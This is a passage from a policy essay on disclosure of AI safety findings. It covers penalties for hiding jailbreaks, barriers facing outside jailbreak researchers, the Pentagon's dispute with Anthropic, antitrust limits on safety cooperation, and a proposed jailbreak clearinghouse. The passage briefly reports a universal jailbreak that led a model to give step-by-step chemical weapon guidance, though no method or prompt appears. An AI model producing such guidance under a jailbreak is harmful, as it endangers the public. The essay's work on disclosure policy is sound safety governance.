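The penalty works only if officials have a reasonable chance of discovering what a developer hid. If that chance were 5%, the fine would have to be $1bn to have the same effect. A penalty may also discourage developers from looking for problems, since nobody can punish them for hiding what they never found. AI Frontiers cites a warning from legal scholars that developers may also avoid documenting risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A penalty for hiding findings should therefore come with a duty to test.

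A harsh response can also encourage disclosure. The June shutdown probably raised T for Anthropic, which then opened its channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Researchers who use it are allowed to publish their findings after agreeing the timing, and to tell other affected developers. But this is only one case, and any findings that other developers hid after June would be missing from the evidence.

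### Obstacles for outside researchers

Outside researchers make a penalty for hiding findings more effective, because they may discover what a developer has concealed. But they have their own reasons to keep quiet. The August 2026 AI Frontiers article says that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model gave step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

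OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is justified while a jailbreak still works, but a permanent ban on disclosure mainly protects the developer's reputation. The article proposes that researchers keep the prompts and harmful outputs secret but be free to describe the work in general terms after the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Under the proposal, they could also tell governments at any time.

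Both authors work on jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms. Even so, the missing channels are easy for anyone to check.

Researchers also worry about legal action. In a 2016 survey of people who look for software flaws, published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of respondents said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, so the fear did not stop most of them. AI researchers may have more reason to worry, because probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and promises of legal protection often exclude jailbreaks.

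In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who assess safety risks and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it does not extend this protection to outside testers. Developers could provide much of the missing protection by promising not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules.

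### Reports from rivals, investors and the developer itself

The reliability of a report depends partly on which findings the reporter would have withheld. Suppose one jailbreak in ten is serious. An investor in the developer reports 40% of the serious jailbreaks it finds and 2% of the minor ones, because any report may reduce the value of its shares. The chance that a jailbreak it reports is serious is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.018), or 69%. A rival reports 90% of the serious ones and 60% of the minor ones, so the chance is 14%. For an independent tester who reports 80% of the serious ones and 10% of the minor ones, the chance is 47%.

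Amazon was an investor in Anthropic in June, but it also builds its own AI models, so its report deserved more trust than a pure rival's and less than a pure investor's. Motives matter much less once someone has reproduced the finding. Under a protocol, anyone who reports a finding should declare their financial interests, and a competitor's report should lead to a quick test, with no restriction until the test is done.

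A developer can gain publicity by warning about its own model, mainly when the warning concerns the model's capabilities. Announcing that a model finds flaws that experts missed also advertises the model, whereas announcing that someone has jailbroken it makes it look worse. Officials should therefore expect to hear a lot about new capabilities and too little about failed safeguards. They could ask developers to report both on the same schedule.

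### When officials can ignore the agreement

A promise of a mild response encourages disclosure only if developers believe it. In the example, the developer that values trust at $20m discloses under the mild policy. Suppose it believes there is a chance x that officials will ignore the agreement and suspend its model, at a cost of $200m. Disclosure then costs the developer (1−x) × $10m + x × $200m + $5m on average. If x is above 2.6%, this exceeds $20m and the developer will hide the finding.

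American policy has changed too often to inspire that much confidence. By late June 2026, some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Congress has not decided who should hold emergency powers. Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, describes one bill that would let the homeland security secretary halt frontier models, another that would leave an emergency switch to private actors, and a third that would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. A developer that makes an agreement with CAISI can't be sure that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, will be making the decisions next year.

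Published criteria would help even if they weren't binding, because everyone could see when officials departed from them. A company could also cite an unexplained departure in court as evidence that a decision was arbitrary. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers protected speech.

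### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had given developers a reason to fear retaliation months before the Fable 5 order. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It kept them partly on principle and partly because of what it had found about its own model. The company told officials that, based on its training and testing, it did not believe Claude was safe for those uses.

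On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide the model. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to the military.

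The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2, whose author complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The law required officials to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but their records don't show which alternatives they considered. On March 4 the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

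Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Lin ruled for the company on August 27, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against it a month later (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
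| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing before the penalty | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to object |
| Was there a security risk? | Officials had no specific reason to expect sabotage | Officials had "ample support" for finding one |
| Result | Actions illegal | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

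The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not buying Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government needs a much stronger reason to punish a company across all its agencies and in its private business than to end a contract.

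Employees of other AI companies told Lin that the measures threatened to discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Despite the label, Anthropic briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview before announcing it in April. By then, though, Lin had temporarily blocked the measures in the case before her, and a smaller company might have been more cautious about disclosure.

An equal-treatment rule would make retaliation harder because officials would have to apply a restriction to every model with the same finding or explain the exception. Government lawyers conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In June, officials would have had to explain why they had not restricted the eight other models that produced the same demonstration as Fable 5. However, officials might respond to such a rule by extending a bad order to everyone.

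A sunset date, on which an order expires unless officials renew it, would let governments act quickly without making the order permanent. A government lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had skipped less intrusive measures because it had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Urgency could have justified a 30-day label on Anthropic while officials gathered evidence, but the Pentagon made the label permanent.

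Court review is valuable but slow. Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, and the Fable 5 controls lasted only 18 days, so courts can't replace the quick appeal in a protocol. Congress could also let companies challenge an order after it has expired, so the next developer would know whether such an order is lawful.

### Antitrust law and the risk of capture

Developers may also need to make agreements with each other, which antitrust law can punish if they reduce competition. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs,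 who want to represent subscribers nationwide, argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow progress, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an illegal agreement than a signed document with dates, but the suit could still make lawyers nervous about safety meetings.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but OpenAI's Sam Altman said the companies did not need to wait for one. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to create an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said he would not support one because the companies could use it to collude.

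Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. However, Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that even the risk of an investigation may deter useful cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, proposes a compromise in which regulators would publish "safe harbors", descriptions of cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity that they would not challenge.

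Antitrust guidance seems better than an exemption, because a protocol requires little that looks like collusion. Sharing the details of a jailbreak so that others can fix it does not raise prices or delay products. Agreeing with each other to delay a release is riskier, but each developer could instead sign its own agreement with the government, and an official would decide on any restriction. The subscribers who sued don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

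Giving officials the decision creates a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford long tests and legal teams, so they may favour rules that smaller rivals can't meet. The Trump administration made this accusation in October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that benefits large companies may still be a good safety rule. Officials could check whether a cheaper test would catch the same dangers, and could exempt models too weak to cause them.

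Independent testers are the main safeguard, provided that the companies they test can't choose or dismiss them. AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks, warn every affected developer and the government at the same time, and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. Researchers could publish after a limited delay. The clearinghouse would be modelled on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Under the proposal, participating developers would pay for researchers' rewards. If they paid through a common fund with fixed contributions, no developer could cut its payment after a bad grade, though the largest ones might still threaten to leave together.
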